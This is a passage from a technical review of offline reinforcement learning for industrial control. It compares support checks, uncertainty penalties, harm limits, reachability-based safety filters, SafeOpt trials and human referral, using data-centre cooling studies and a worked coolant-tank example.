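The long rollouts reduce the effect of errors in the last state's value, which is one purpose of pessimism in other methods. Sims and colleagues showed that short rollouts can end in states whose values training never corrects. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 20 in the last state's value still contributes 19 after five steps, but only 1.5 after 256. Longer rollouts also give the model's own errors more time to grow. NEUBAY limits these errors by rescaling the model's internal signals, which keeps the predicted change per step within a fixed bound.

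NEUBAY also checks support, ending a rollout when its dynamics models disagree more than they do at any recorded state-action pair. It then uses a learned estimate of the return from that point, whereas MOReL assigns a terrible outcome. Its policies can therefore still learn to take actions at the edge of the data, but the models don't simulate far beyond it.

Tighter cut-offs lowered the average score on twelve D4RL datasets of walking and running robots. The score fell from 80.1 to 45.1 when rollouts ended at the level that 99% of recorded pairs stay below, and to 22.5 at the 90% level. Ni and colleagues attribute the fall to inflated value estimates after short rollouts, so it isn't direct evidence that the tighter cut-offs excluded good actions.

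Their test of penalties is more direct. They scaled the models' disagreement to average 1 on the records, subtracted λ times this value from the reward, and changed nothing else. The table shows average scores, and the last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
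| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties made little difference on the D4RL robots, while large ones lowered the average score in every group. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score, perhaps because the robot earns a reward only at the goal, and small penalties at every step can add up to more than that reward.

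Some gains were much larger than the averages. On one set of Hopper records from a mediocre policy, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. But the best penalty differed between datasets, and finding it required a simulator, as did finding GORMPO's λ.

The quality and variety of the records also mattered. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets into three groups and counted how often NEUBAY was among the best methods:

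- With low-quality records, it was among the best on 5 of 11 datasets.
- With medium-quality records that covered a moderate range of behaviour, it was among the best on 5 of 7.
- With medium-quality records that covered a narrow range, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

The narrow group is a warning for industrial plants, whose logs usually come from one controller or a few operators with fixed habits. These plants could gain the most from new actions, but their logs also give models the least information about what those actions would do.

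NEUBAY scored lower on average than the best conservative methods, with 80.1 against 83.6 on the D4RL robots and 28.8 against 64.9 on the full set of mazes. It set new records on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each dataset in the simulator, as is common in these benchmarks. They recommend the method where the policy can adapt during use, and suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

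### Cooling systems that went beyond past practice

Data centres are a good test of these ideas because their cooling systems resemble the tank and their records cover a narrow range of actions. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to control the air-cooling units in a commercial data centre's server rooms. A room with 11 units has 22 settings (a fan speed and a water valve for each unit) and about 80 measurements of its state. The records came from conventional controllers cautiously tuned to prevent overheating, so the data covered only a small part of what the equipment could do.

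Zhan and colleagues argue that most offline methods stay too close to such records to be useful. They therefore built two kinds of physical knowledge into the dynamics model. A graph connects each sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it, so the model doesn't have to discover the layout of the room from data. The model also has to respect time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the underlying laws of physics stay the same if time runs backwards. Training enforces this in four steps:

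1. An encoder compresses the measurements and settings into an internal state z and an internal action a.
2. A forward model f predicts how much the internal state will change in the next step.
3. A reverse model g starts from the predicted next state and predicts the change back.
4. Training penalises the size of f(z, a) + g(z + f(z, a), a), which is zero if the backward step exactly undoes the forward one.

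This condition rules out many models that fit the records but behave erratically elsewhere. It can't show that a prediction is right. In the tank, a forward model that predicts a fall of 1 °C at 85% and a reverse model that predicts a rise of 1 °C satisfy the condition even if the true fall is 3 °C. The heat balance is a stronger constraint because it specifies how cooling depends on the valve.

Training rewarded the policy both for staying close to the recorded data and for being consistent with the symmetry. The physical knowledge therefore loosened the support constraint without replacing it.

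In 2,000 hours of experiments in the working data centre, the system used 14% to 21% less cooling energy and never violated a safety or operating limit. These figures don't show how far the policy went beyond the records, because savings of this size don't require very unusual settings. A fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% cuts its power use by about 27%.

The safety record of zero violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging but short. If each hour is an independent test, the true rate could still be as high as about one violation in 670 hours (95% confidence), or 13 a year. Because the data centre could not tolerate violations, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a separate testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

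A simulator can also extend the records beyond past practice. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy on historical sensor data and simulated data for conditions that could occur but had not yet. If a support check treats the simulated rows like any others, it will accept the actions in them, and its reliability for those actions will depend on the simulator's accuracy. Zhan and colleagues chose not to rely on a simulator because they consider accurate ones for server rooms exceptionally hard to build.

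An earlier system let the policy try unfamiliar settings on real equipment, within limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The algorithm, which builds on one Google had used to cool its data centres, drew 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes, all within fixed limits on each setting. An ensemble predicted each action's energy use and 24 quantities, such as temperatures, that had to stay within limits.

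The algorithm then discarded any action for which the predicted value of a limited quantity plus α × σ exceeded the limit, where σ is the ensemble's disagreement. Uncertain actions therefore needed a larger safety margin. Among the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus α × σ, which favours familiar actions. Sometimes it subtracted α × σ instead, which favours actions with uncertain energy use.

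Suppose α is 1, and a familiar action has a predicted energy use of 100 with a disagreement of 1, while a new one has 98 with a disagreement of 5. The usual rule adds the disagreement to the prediction, giving 101 and 103, so the algorithm chooses the familiar action. The exploring rule subtracts it, giving 99 and 93, so the algorithm chooses the new one. But if the new action's predicted water temperature is 7.0 °C with a disagreement of 0.5, the total of 7.5 °C exceeds a limit of 7.2 °C, and the algorithm discards the action under both rules. Unlike a support check, the algorithm treats uncertainty about energy use differently from uncertainty about whether an action breaks a limit, which is much more dangerous.

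Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their system and Trane's existing controller so that both ran in comparable weather. The new system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It also retrained every day on the latest data, so the actions it tried gradually broadened the data it learned from. It stayed within its limits only as far as its predictions were accurate. Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee that future measurements would stay within the limits, that small violations were acceptable in these buildings, and that they sometimes had to adjust the system by hand.

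These results show that policies can improve on past practice without a known accident, but the evidence is thin for such a widely discussed application. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployed systems has not kept pace with advances in the algorithms. Successful projects are also more likely to be published than those that caused overheating.

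### Why some loss is unavoidable

The best argument for rejection is that the records alone don't show whether a new action is good or bad. Two tanks could have identical logs but respond differently when the valve is opened to 85% at 80 °C. One cools by 3 °C an hour. In the other, the coolant pump trips once the valve is more than 80% open, cooling stops, and the tank heats up by 14 °C an hour. Nobody has opened either valve beyond 75%, so any rule that uses only the log has to treat the two tanks alike. Accepting 85% would overheat the second tank, while rejecting it would forgo useful cooling in the first.

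Tumay and colleagues write that constraints tied to the data may suppress good actions, but also that a model's errors outside the data can lead to catastrophic failures in medical tasks.

Kidambi and colleagues use a chain of states to turn this argument into a lower bound on what any method must lose. Each state has three possible actions, and only the last state gives a reward, which is 1 per step. The records show only how to leave the first state, one action that leads back from the second, and how to collect the reward in the last.

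The learner can't tell what an action does without seeing its result, so for any policy it chooses, there is a version of the chain in which its guesses from the second state onward mostly lead backwards. The learner then takes so long to reach the reward that discounting makes the reward almost worthless.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof uses a chain of 46 steps. A policy that follows the chain to its end earns 0.99⁴⁶ × 100 ≈ 63 from the first state, while the learner earns about 0. If the system starts in the first state 5% of the time and otherwise in the last state, which is worth 100, the best policy is worth 95 + 0.05 × 63 ≈ 98.2 and the learner's is worth about 95. The learner loses about 3.2 even though the best policy spends less than 2% of its discounted time on unrecorded state-action pairs.

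In general form, the bound states that the loss can be at least

[R / (4(1 − γ)²)] · ε / ln(1/(1 − γ))

where R is the largest reward, γ the discount factor, and ε the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on unrecorded pairs. The constants in the published proof don't quite work out. At γ = 0.99, the chain spends about eight times as much time on unrecorded pairs as the formula assumes. The formula is therefore more useful for how the loss grows with ε and the time horizon than for exact figures.

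The bound also describes the worst case, and it assumes that untried actions are interchangeable labels, which is false for most physical systems. In the tank, this assumption would allow an 85% valve opening to behave like a 30% opening or a closed valve. An engineer who knows that a wider opening admits more coolant can rule out those possibilities, so the bound no longer applies. It also does not apply if the policy can try an action and observe the result, because the bound covers only policies learned entirely from the records.

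The bound shows that an algorithm can't avoid the loss by processing the same records more cleverly, so any improvement has to come from outside those records. This doesn't justify rejecting every new action. The bound measures lost reward, not danger, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular rejection was wise.

### What happens after a rejection

A real tank has no HALT state, and its temperature keeps changing while the planner selects an action. Rejecting an action therefore always means doing something else, and whether the rejection makes the tank safer depends on what is done instead.

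In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the management system checked each action, could change it before passing it to the equipment, and could switch safely back to its normal controller. This works well when the normal controller can handle the situation, but the situations it can't handle are often missing from the records. Tumay and colleagues point out, for example, that most patients in their heart-pump data received adequate support and stayed stable, while cases of insufficient treatment were rare.

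Suppose a fault raises the tank's heat production from 14 to 16 °C an hour, and the temperature has reached 82 °C with the valve 70% open. The log records no valve settings at temperatures above 80 °C, so every action is unsupported, including the 74% opening that the operators' formula would give. By the simple heat balance, the temperature rises by 2 °C an hour at 70% and by 1 °C at 75%, and it falls by 1 °C at 85%. If damage starts at 86 °C, the valve can stay at 70% for only two hours before damage begins.

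A strict check with a threshold of 0.05 rejects all of these settings. One possible fallback, which Yu and colleagues used in their driving tests, is to take the rejected action with the lowest score. Openings between 65% and 75% have the lowest scores here. They are about 0.1 from the nearest records, while 85% is more than twice as far away. The fallback therefore picks a setting that lets the tank keep heating.

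Making a better choice requires comparing outcomes. Suppose a ruined tank costs 200, a shutdown costs 20 in lost production, and the extra coolant costs 1. Suppose also that if the plant waits, the fault clears in time in 40% of cases. Opening the valve to 85% has a 5% risk of ruining the tank, mainly because the pump might fail, and an orderly shutdown has a 1% risk.

| Choice | Chance of ruin | Direct cost | Expected total cost |
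|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve to 85% | 5% | 1 | 11 |
| Leave the valve at 70% | 60% | 0 | 120 |
| Shut down | 1% | 20 | 22 |

Opening the valve, the untried action, is the best choice, and waiting is by far the worst. Opening the valve remains better than shutting down as long as its risk is below 10.5%. The log can't be used to estimate that risk, so the estimate has to come from the heat balance, the pump's specifications and the operators' judgement.

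Shutting down isn't always safe either. If it also stopped the coolant pump while the liquid kept producing heat, the chance of ruin might be 50%. The expected cost would then be 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120, the same as for waiting.

In an ordinary hour at 80 °C, however, rejecting 85% is the right decision. The tank is steady at 70%, so leaving the valve alone has an expected cost near zero, while opening it to 85% still has an expected cost of 11. The distance between 85% and the records is nearly the same in both situations, so a fixed threshold can't accept the action in the emergency and reject it in an ordinary hour.

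## Safety checks that can be added to the support check

To learn more about an action's consequences, engineers can supplement the support check with a limit on predicted harm, a calculation of which states make failure unavoidable, careful trials on the real system, or human review. These additions correct different errors, but some errors remain even when all four are used.

### A separate limit on harm

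A limit on harm can stop a harmful action that the support check accepts, provided that someone has defined the harm and the records show it. OGSRL (Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning), the method of Yan and colleagues, takes the records, a reward and a list of harms. It produces a policy by solving

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≤ c_g and V_j(π) ≤ c_j for every harm j

Here V_r(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward in the learned model. The "guardian" g is a support check that equals 1 for a pair outside the data envelope and 0 for one inside it, so V_g(π) is the expected discounted number of unsupported steps. V_j(π) is the expected discounted total of harm j, and the c values are the limits.

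In the tank example, the plant could match its list of alarms to the log and limit the planner to one expected alarm per 1,000 hours. The pair of 80 °C and 65% led to an alarm three times out of five. If that is the true rate and no other setting causes alarms, the planner can choose this pair in at most 0.001/0.6 of all hours, or about 17 in 10,000, compared with 5,000 in 10,000 under the support check alone.

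Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database. The policy chose doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. The harms were blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. The reward was higher when a standard organ-failure score was lower. The table shows averages over five runs.

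| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | More treatment after unsafe readings | Estimated mortality | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% | 73.5 |
| No guardian, no harm limits | under 0.1% | 2.5% | not available | 7.4 |
| Harm limits only | under 0.1% | 49.6% | not available | 7.7 |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 36.9% | 2.32% | 112.3 |
| Guardian and harm limits | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% | 111.0 |

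Harm limits without the guardian barely improved the reward, probably because the harm predictions come from the same unreliable model as all the other predictions. Adding the limits to the guardian lowered estimated mortality further, with almost no loss of reward.

Yan and colleagues tested these treatments only on simulated patients. The simulation used a nearest-neighbour model of the hospital records, and the policies were trained on a model of the same kind. A policy that exploited the model's errors would score well in this test, so the 78% reduction in mortality relative to clinicians is weak evidence about real patients. The comparison between the rows is more informative, although it has the same weakness.

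The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. In the theory, the envelope is the smallest region of a certain polynomial shape that leaves out at most a share α_c of the N records. Yan and colleagues state that the chance that this region extends beyond the support is at most exp(−2N²(α_c − α)), where α is a smaller share that the engineer also chooses. But their proof gives exp(−2N(α_c − α)²). If the two shares differ by 0.01, 95% confidence requires 13 records under the stated formula and about 15,000 under the one in the proof. The proof also assumes that a region with a smaller volume must lie inside a larger one, which isn't true in general. The experiments used a density estimate instead of the polynomial region, so the theorem doesn't cover the guardian they tested.

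A second result limits how often the policy leaves the envelope. The chance of at least one unsupported step is at most the expected number of such steps. If the expected discounted number is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, the chance of leaving the envelope within 20 steps is at most 0.05/0.99¹⁹, or about 6%, as long as the learned model correctly predicts where the policy goes.

A third result says that the real harm will stay within its limits if the engineer tightens them by enough to cover the model's errors. Part of that margin covers what could happen after step H, when the policy may have left the envelope:

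γᴴ⁺¹ · (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)²

times the largest harm possible in one step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, this is about 8,200, although the total discounted harm can never exceed 100 times that largest harm. The term falls below 1 only if H is at least 917, which is about five months of four-hourly decisions.

Even a correct limit doesn't cover harms that nobody listed. It also wouldn't have stopped the planner from choosing 30% at 70 °C with the second pump off, because the model predicts slight cooling there. Hidden causes still require sensitivity analysis or monitoring of prediction errors. Finally, the limit applies to average harm, and Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-OCBF* that such limits are insufficient where even a single violation is unacceptable.

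### Looking ahead to unavoidable failure

Reachability analysis checks whether a system can still avoid failure. It starts from a set of failure states and finds all the earlier states from which every course of action ends in one of them. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot that has yanked up the bottom of an open bag of sweets. The sweets are still inside, but they will spill whatever the robot does next.

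Suppose the fault in the tank has raised heat production to 16 °C an hour, the temperature is 81 °C and the valve is 60% open. Damage starts above 86 °C, and the valve's motor can open it by only 5 percentage points an hour. By the simple heat balance, the temperature rises by 3 °C in the first hour with the valve at 65%, by 2 °C in the second at 70% and by 1 °C in the third at 75%, then stops rising at 80%. It peaks at 87 °C, so damage is already unavoidable at 81 °C, 5 °C below the limit. A check that predicts only one hour ahead would give 84 °C and accept the action. If the operators had started opening the valve further at 79 °C, the temperature would have peaked at 85 °C.

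The calculation uses a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states. In the tank it is 86 minus the temperature. The value of a state is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the next state. V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it always takes the best available action, so it is −1 at 81 °C and +1 at 79 °C in this example. Lyapunov density models look ahead in much the same way, with data density in place of distance from failure.

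A safety filter uses V at run time. It predicts the next state under the proposed action and allows the action if V at that state is above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. The filter works with any planner or human operator because it doesn't depend on how they choose actions.

Nakamura and colleagues computed V inside a learned dynamics model, using a classifier trained on labelled camera images to detect failures. They acknowledge that even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier. In one simulation, the data included no drives into a dangerous region, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

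*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* proposes treating unreliable predictions as failures too. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where z is the model's compressed internal state, u its uncertainty about the latest step, ε a threshold and κ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The filter then steers away early from both, including from states where every available action would lead somewhere uncertain.

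To compute u, the method trains five to ten small networks that each predict a normal distribution for the next internal state. It then takes

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Noise that all the networks expect appears in both terms and largely cancels. Suppose two networks predict tank temperatures that are 1 °C apart. If both expect noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C, u is about 0.12, and if both expect 0.1 °C, it is about 0.69. If they agree completely, u is zero however noisy the tank is, unlike MOPO's score.

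The threshold is set by conformal prediction applied to whole runs rather than single steps, because the steps within a run depend on each other. For a robot playing the block game Jenga, the team held out 30 runs and found, for each, the uncertainty that 90% of its steps stay below. The threshold is the 28th smallest of these 30 values (0.9 × 31 = 27.9, rounded up). A new run from the same source then has at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps pass. Using each run's highest uncertainty would have extended the guarantee to every step, but the team found that this made the threshold too loose to catch unfamiliar steps, and neither version limits how many such steps are missed.

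#### Results in simulation and on a robot

In one driving test, none of the 1,000 recorded drives entered the failure region, so the filter could detect it only from uncertainty. It classified 5% of unsafe states as safe and correctly classified 93% of safe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 56%. A density score based only on the predicted state classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 12% for a score that also used the action. This fits the earlier finding that a predicted state can look familiar when the action does not.

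A second driving test added an obstacle and included 50 random drives in the data, some of which hit the obstacle. From 181 difficult starting points, the car stayed safe in 82% of runs with the uncertainty term and 63% without it. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starting points, it stayed safe in 97% of runs with the term and 98% without it, so the term helped only in hard cases. With 500 or more random drives in the data, the term no longer improved the filter's accuracy, because the data contained enough failures for the model to predict them.

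The team also used the task of pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 simulated runs per filter.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertainty u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and ordinary ensemble disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

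Ordinary disagreement led to slightly fewer failures than u but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. With u, a fifth of the runs still failed. When the team varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 22%, compared with 52% without a filter.

In a further test, a policy trained with a soft penalty on uncertainty, similar to MOPO's, failed in 63% of runs on the original blocks. Adding the hard filter at run time reduced failures to 26%, although 33% of runs were then unfinished. The penalty therefore did not make the filter unnecessary.

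On the real robot, the team replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had each toppled the Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with the filter for known failures only, a large difference even for so few runs. But every sequence was a known failure, so the test gives little evidence of how often the filter would obstruct good moves, though a human operator could tilt and extract blocks with the filter running.

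The filter does not guarantee that failures won't happen. It assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing external disturbs it. Its networks can also all make similar wrong predictions, a problem that Yu and colleagues' training penalty only partly addresses.

#### Barrier functions learned from records

A barrier function can do the same job without imagined rollouts. Tayal and colleagues learn one directly from recorded transitions, using the recursion for V above, so training needs no dynamics model. The method still needs some knowledge of the dynamics at run time to calculate how each action changes the barrier. They argue that earlier barriers learned from records, including Castañeda and colleagues', are too cautious because they follow the distribution of the data and don't represent how the system moves towards failure.

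The recursion takes the best action in each state, which may not have been recorded. Using only recorded actions avoids this, but averaging over them measures how safe the behaviour policy was rather than how safe the system could be. Tayal and colleagues use an expectile, an average that gives more weight to values above it than to values below. If nine recorded actions lead to a margin of 0 and one leads to a margin of 1, the ordinary average is 0.1. An expectile that weights upward deviations nine times as heavily is 0.5, which is closer to the best recorded action's margin of 1.

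They prove a one-step safety guarantee for the ideal case with no learning error, and report substantially fewer violations than with competing methods. But an expectile that gives more weight to better outcomes can rate an action highly when its good results were due to luck. At 70 °C with the valve 30% open, it gives the ten hours that ended at 85 °C even less weight than the average did, although those hours show what happens when the second pump is off.

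### Cautious trials that widen the envelope

A trial can show whether an untried action is good, which neither kind of filter can do. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Yanan Sui and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a rule for choosing trials that are unlikely to do damage. An engineer supplies a measurable safety quantity, a limit h for it, at least one setting known to be safe, and a bound L on how quickly the quantity can change between settings. SafeOpt produces a growing set of settings that the system may try, along with new records of what they do.

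A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the safety quantity at each setting, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Its lower confidence bound is μ − βσ, where β sets the level of caution. A new setting v′ becomes eligible if, for some setting v already accepted,

μ(v) − βσ(v) − L · |v′ − v| ≥ h

When the tank is at 80 °C, the highest recorded opening is 75%. To keep the coolant pump from overloading, the engineer measures how many amperes its motor has in reserve and requires at least zero. At 75%, the estimated reserve is 10 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 2, so the lower bound is 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9 amperes. If the reserve can fall by at most 1.5 amperes per percentage point of opening, the lower bound reaches zero at 81%. The plant may therefore try 81%, but not 85%, where the bound is 9 − 1.5 × 10 = −6 amperes.

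Suppose the trial at 81% shows a reserve of 7 amperes, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower bound there is 6 amperes, which allows an increase of another 4 percentage points. This one intermediate trial therefore makes 85% eligible, a setting that a strict support check would always reject. SafeOpt considers the eligible settings that might be the best or might extend the safe set, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain.

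If the assumptions hold, the method stays within the limit with high probability and ends up near the best setting it can reach through safe steps. This guarantee depends mostly on the smoothness assumption. If the reserve actually falls by 3 amperes per point, the trial at 81% overloads the pump. If the engineer chooses a cautious bound of 9 amperes per point, the first trial can go no further than 76%.

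A sudden change is worse, as in the second of the two tanks with identical logs, where the pump trips once the valve is more than 80% open. If a separate cut-out causes the trip, an engineer can't predict it from the motor's reserve, and the trial at 81% stops the cooling. The tank then heats up by 14 °C an hour and reaches 86 °C in about 25 minutes. An engineer should therefore look up the pump's cut-outs before the trial, since physical knowledge can reveal jumps that no smooth model will predict. The engineer should also keep the trial short and have someone ready to restart the pump.

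SafeOpt also needs evidence that its starting settings are safe, which the support check doesn't provide. For example, the log contains 65% at 80 °C, even though alarms followed. SafeOpt can't reach a good setting that lies beyond a band of dangerous ones. It was designed for trials whose results are known before the next one begins, so it would miss corrosion that takes months to appear. It also doesn't by itself account for heat that carries over from one hour to the next.

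### Referral to a person

Sometimes neither the proposed action nor the fallback has enough support. If even the safest action available to the uncertainty-aware filter leads to an uncertain prediction, the robot halts and requests human help. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when the target block was a different colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training images. Halting is less suitable when the process continues without the controller, as in a tank that keeps heating up, so a plant also needs a rule for what happens until the reviewer responds.

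A reviewer can't do much with a message that an action is "outside the data". For the faulty tank at 82 °C, a useful display would show:

- the proposed opening of 85% and the nearest recorded settings, with what followed them
- the predicted change for 85% (a fall of 1 °C an hour) and for leaving the valve at 70% (a rise of 2 °C an hour)
- the assumption behind these predictions, which is that the pump can deliver the extra flow
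- the time left before damage, which is two hours if nobody acts

The reviewer might know something that the log doesn't contain, such as the pump's condition. This is the main advantage of referral over another automatic check.

In Sivaraman and colleagues' study of sepsis advice, physicians corrected much of the system's bad advice, which is some measured evidence about review quality. But each physician had a handful of written cases and no queue of alarms, so the result is a poor guide to how people perform when referrals arrive all day.

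The reviewer's workload can be large even with a good check. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose 1% of its proposals are unsupported, and the check catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The reviewer gets about 17 referrals a day, and fewer than three involve unsupported actions. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes almost three hours. A reviewer who finds that most referrals are harmless may start approving them without much thought. In the block test, the uncertainty-aware filter overrode 38% of actions in runs that averaged 96 steps. No person could review each of these, so the filter has to handle most of them and refer only the cases it can't resolve.

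With referral, the reviewer also never sees the actions that the checks accept. The operator who knows about the second pump would probably object to 30% at 70 °C, but a support check accepts that setting, so it is never reviewed. A plant can catch some of these cases by also sending the reviewer a random sample of accepted actions, and every accepted action that the planner uses much more often than the operators did.

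### Testing the checks

Developers often report how accurately a check separates supported from unsupported pairs, but this figure is a poor measure of safety. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 proposals, 900 are supported and 100 are not. The check accepts 880 of the supported proposals and rejects 70 of the unsupported ones, so it classifies 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A check that accepted every proposal would score 90%.

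The next table sorts the same proposals by their consequences. "Beneficial" means safe and better than the fallback.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Beneficial | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe but no better than the fallback | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The support check accepts 50 of the 80 unsafe actions and rejects 40 of the 100 beneficial ones. Suppose 30 of the 50 accepted unsafe actions are supported by past data and the other 20 are unsupported actions that the check missed. Perfect detection of support would then remove only those 20. Stopping the other 30 would require a limit on harm or some other source of information.

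A test should report accepted unsafe actions and rejected beneficial actions separately. A single combined score would hide whether the errors ruined a tank or wasted a few litres of coolant. The block test comes close, because it reports failures and unfinished runs separately.

The proposals also have to come from the states and actions that the new policy will produce. Suppose the planner rates the 30 supported but unsafe actions highly and proposes them five times as often, in place of harmless supported ones. The check still correctly classifies all 150 as supported, so detection accuracy stays at 95%, but the number of accepted unsafe actions rises from 50 to 170.

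Collecting such proposals is difficult before the policy is in use. A plant can let the planner make suggestions while the operators stay in control, but the planner then receives only the temperatures that result from the operators' choices. A simulator removes this restriction if it is independent of the model used to train the policy. Otherwise, the test can repeat the model's mistakes, as it could in the sepsis simulation.

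Nobody observes what effect a rejected action would have had, so estimating how many rejected actions would have been beneficial requires a simulator, a cautious trial or an expert's judgement.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted action in 1,000 is unsafe, an engineer must test about 3,000 independent accepted actions and find none unsafe. The result holds only under the test conditions, so the engineer has to measure again when the planner, the equipment or the range of permitted settings changes.
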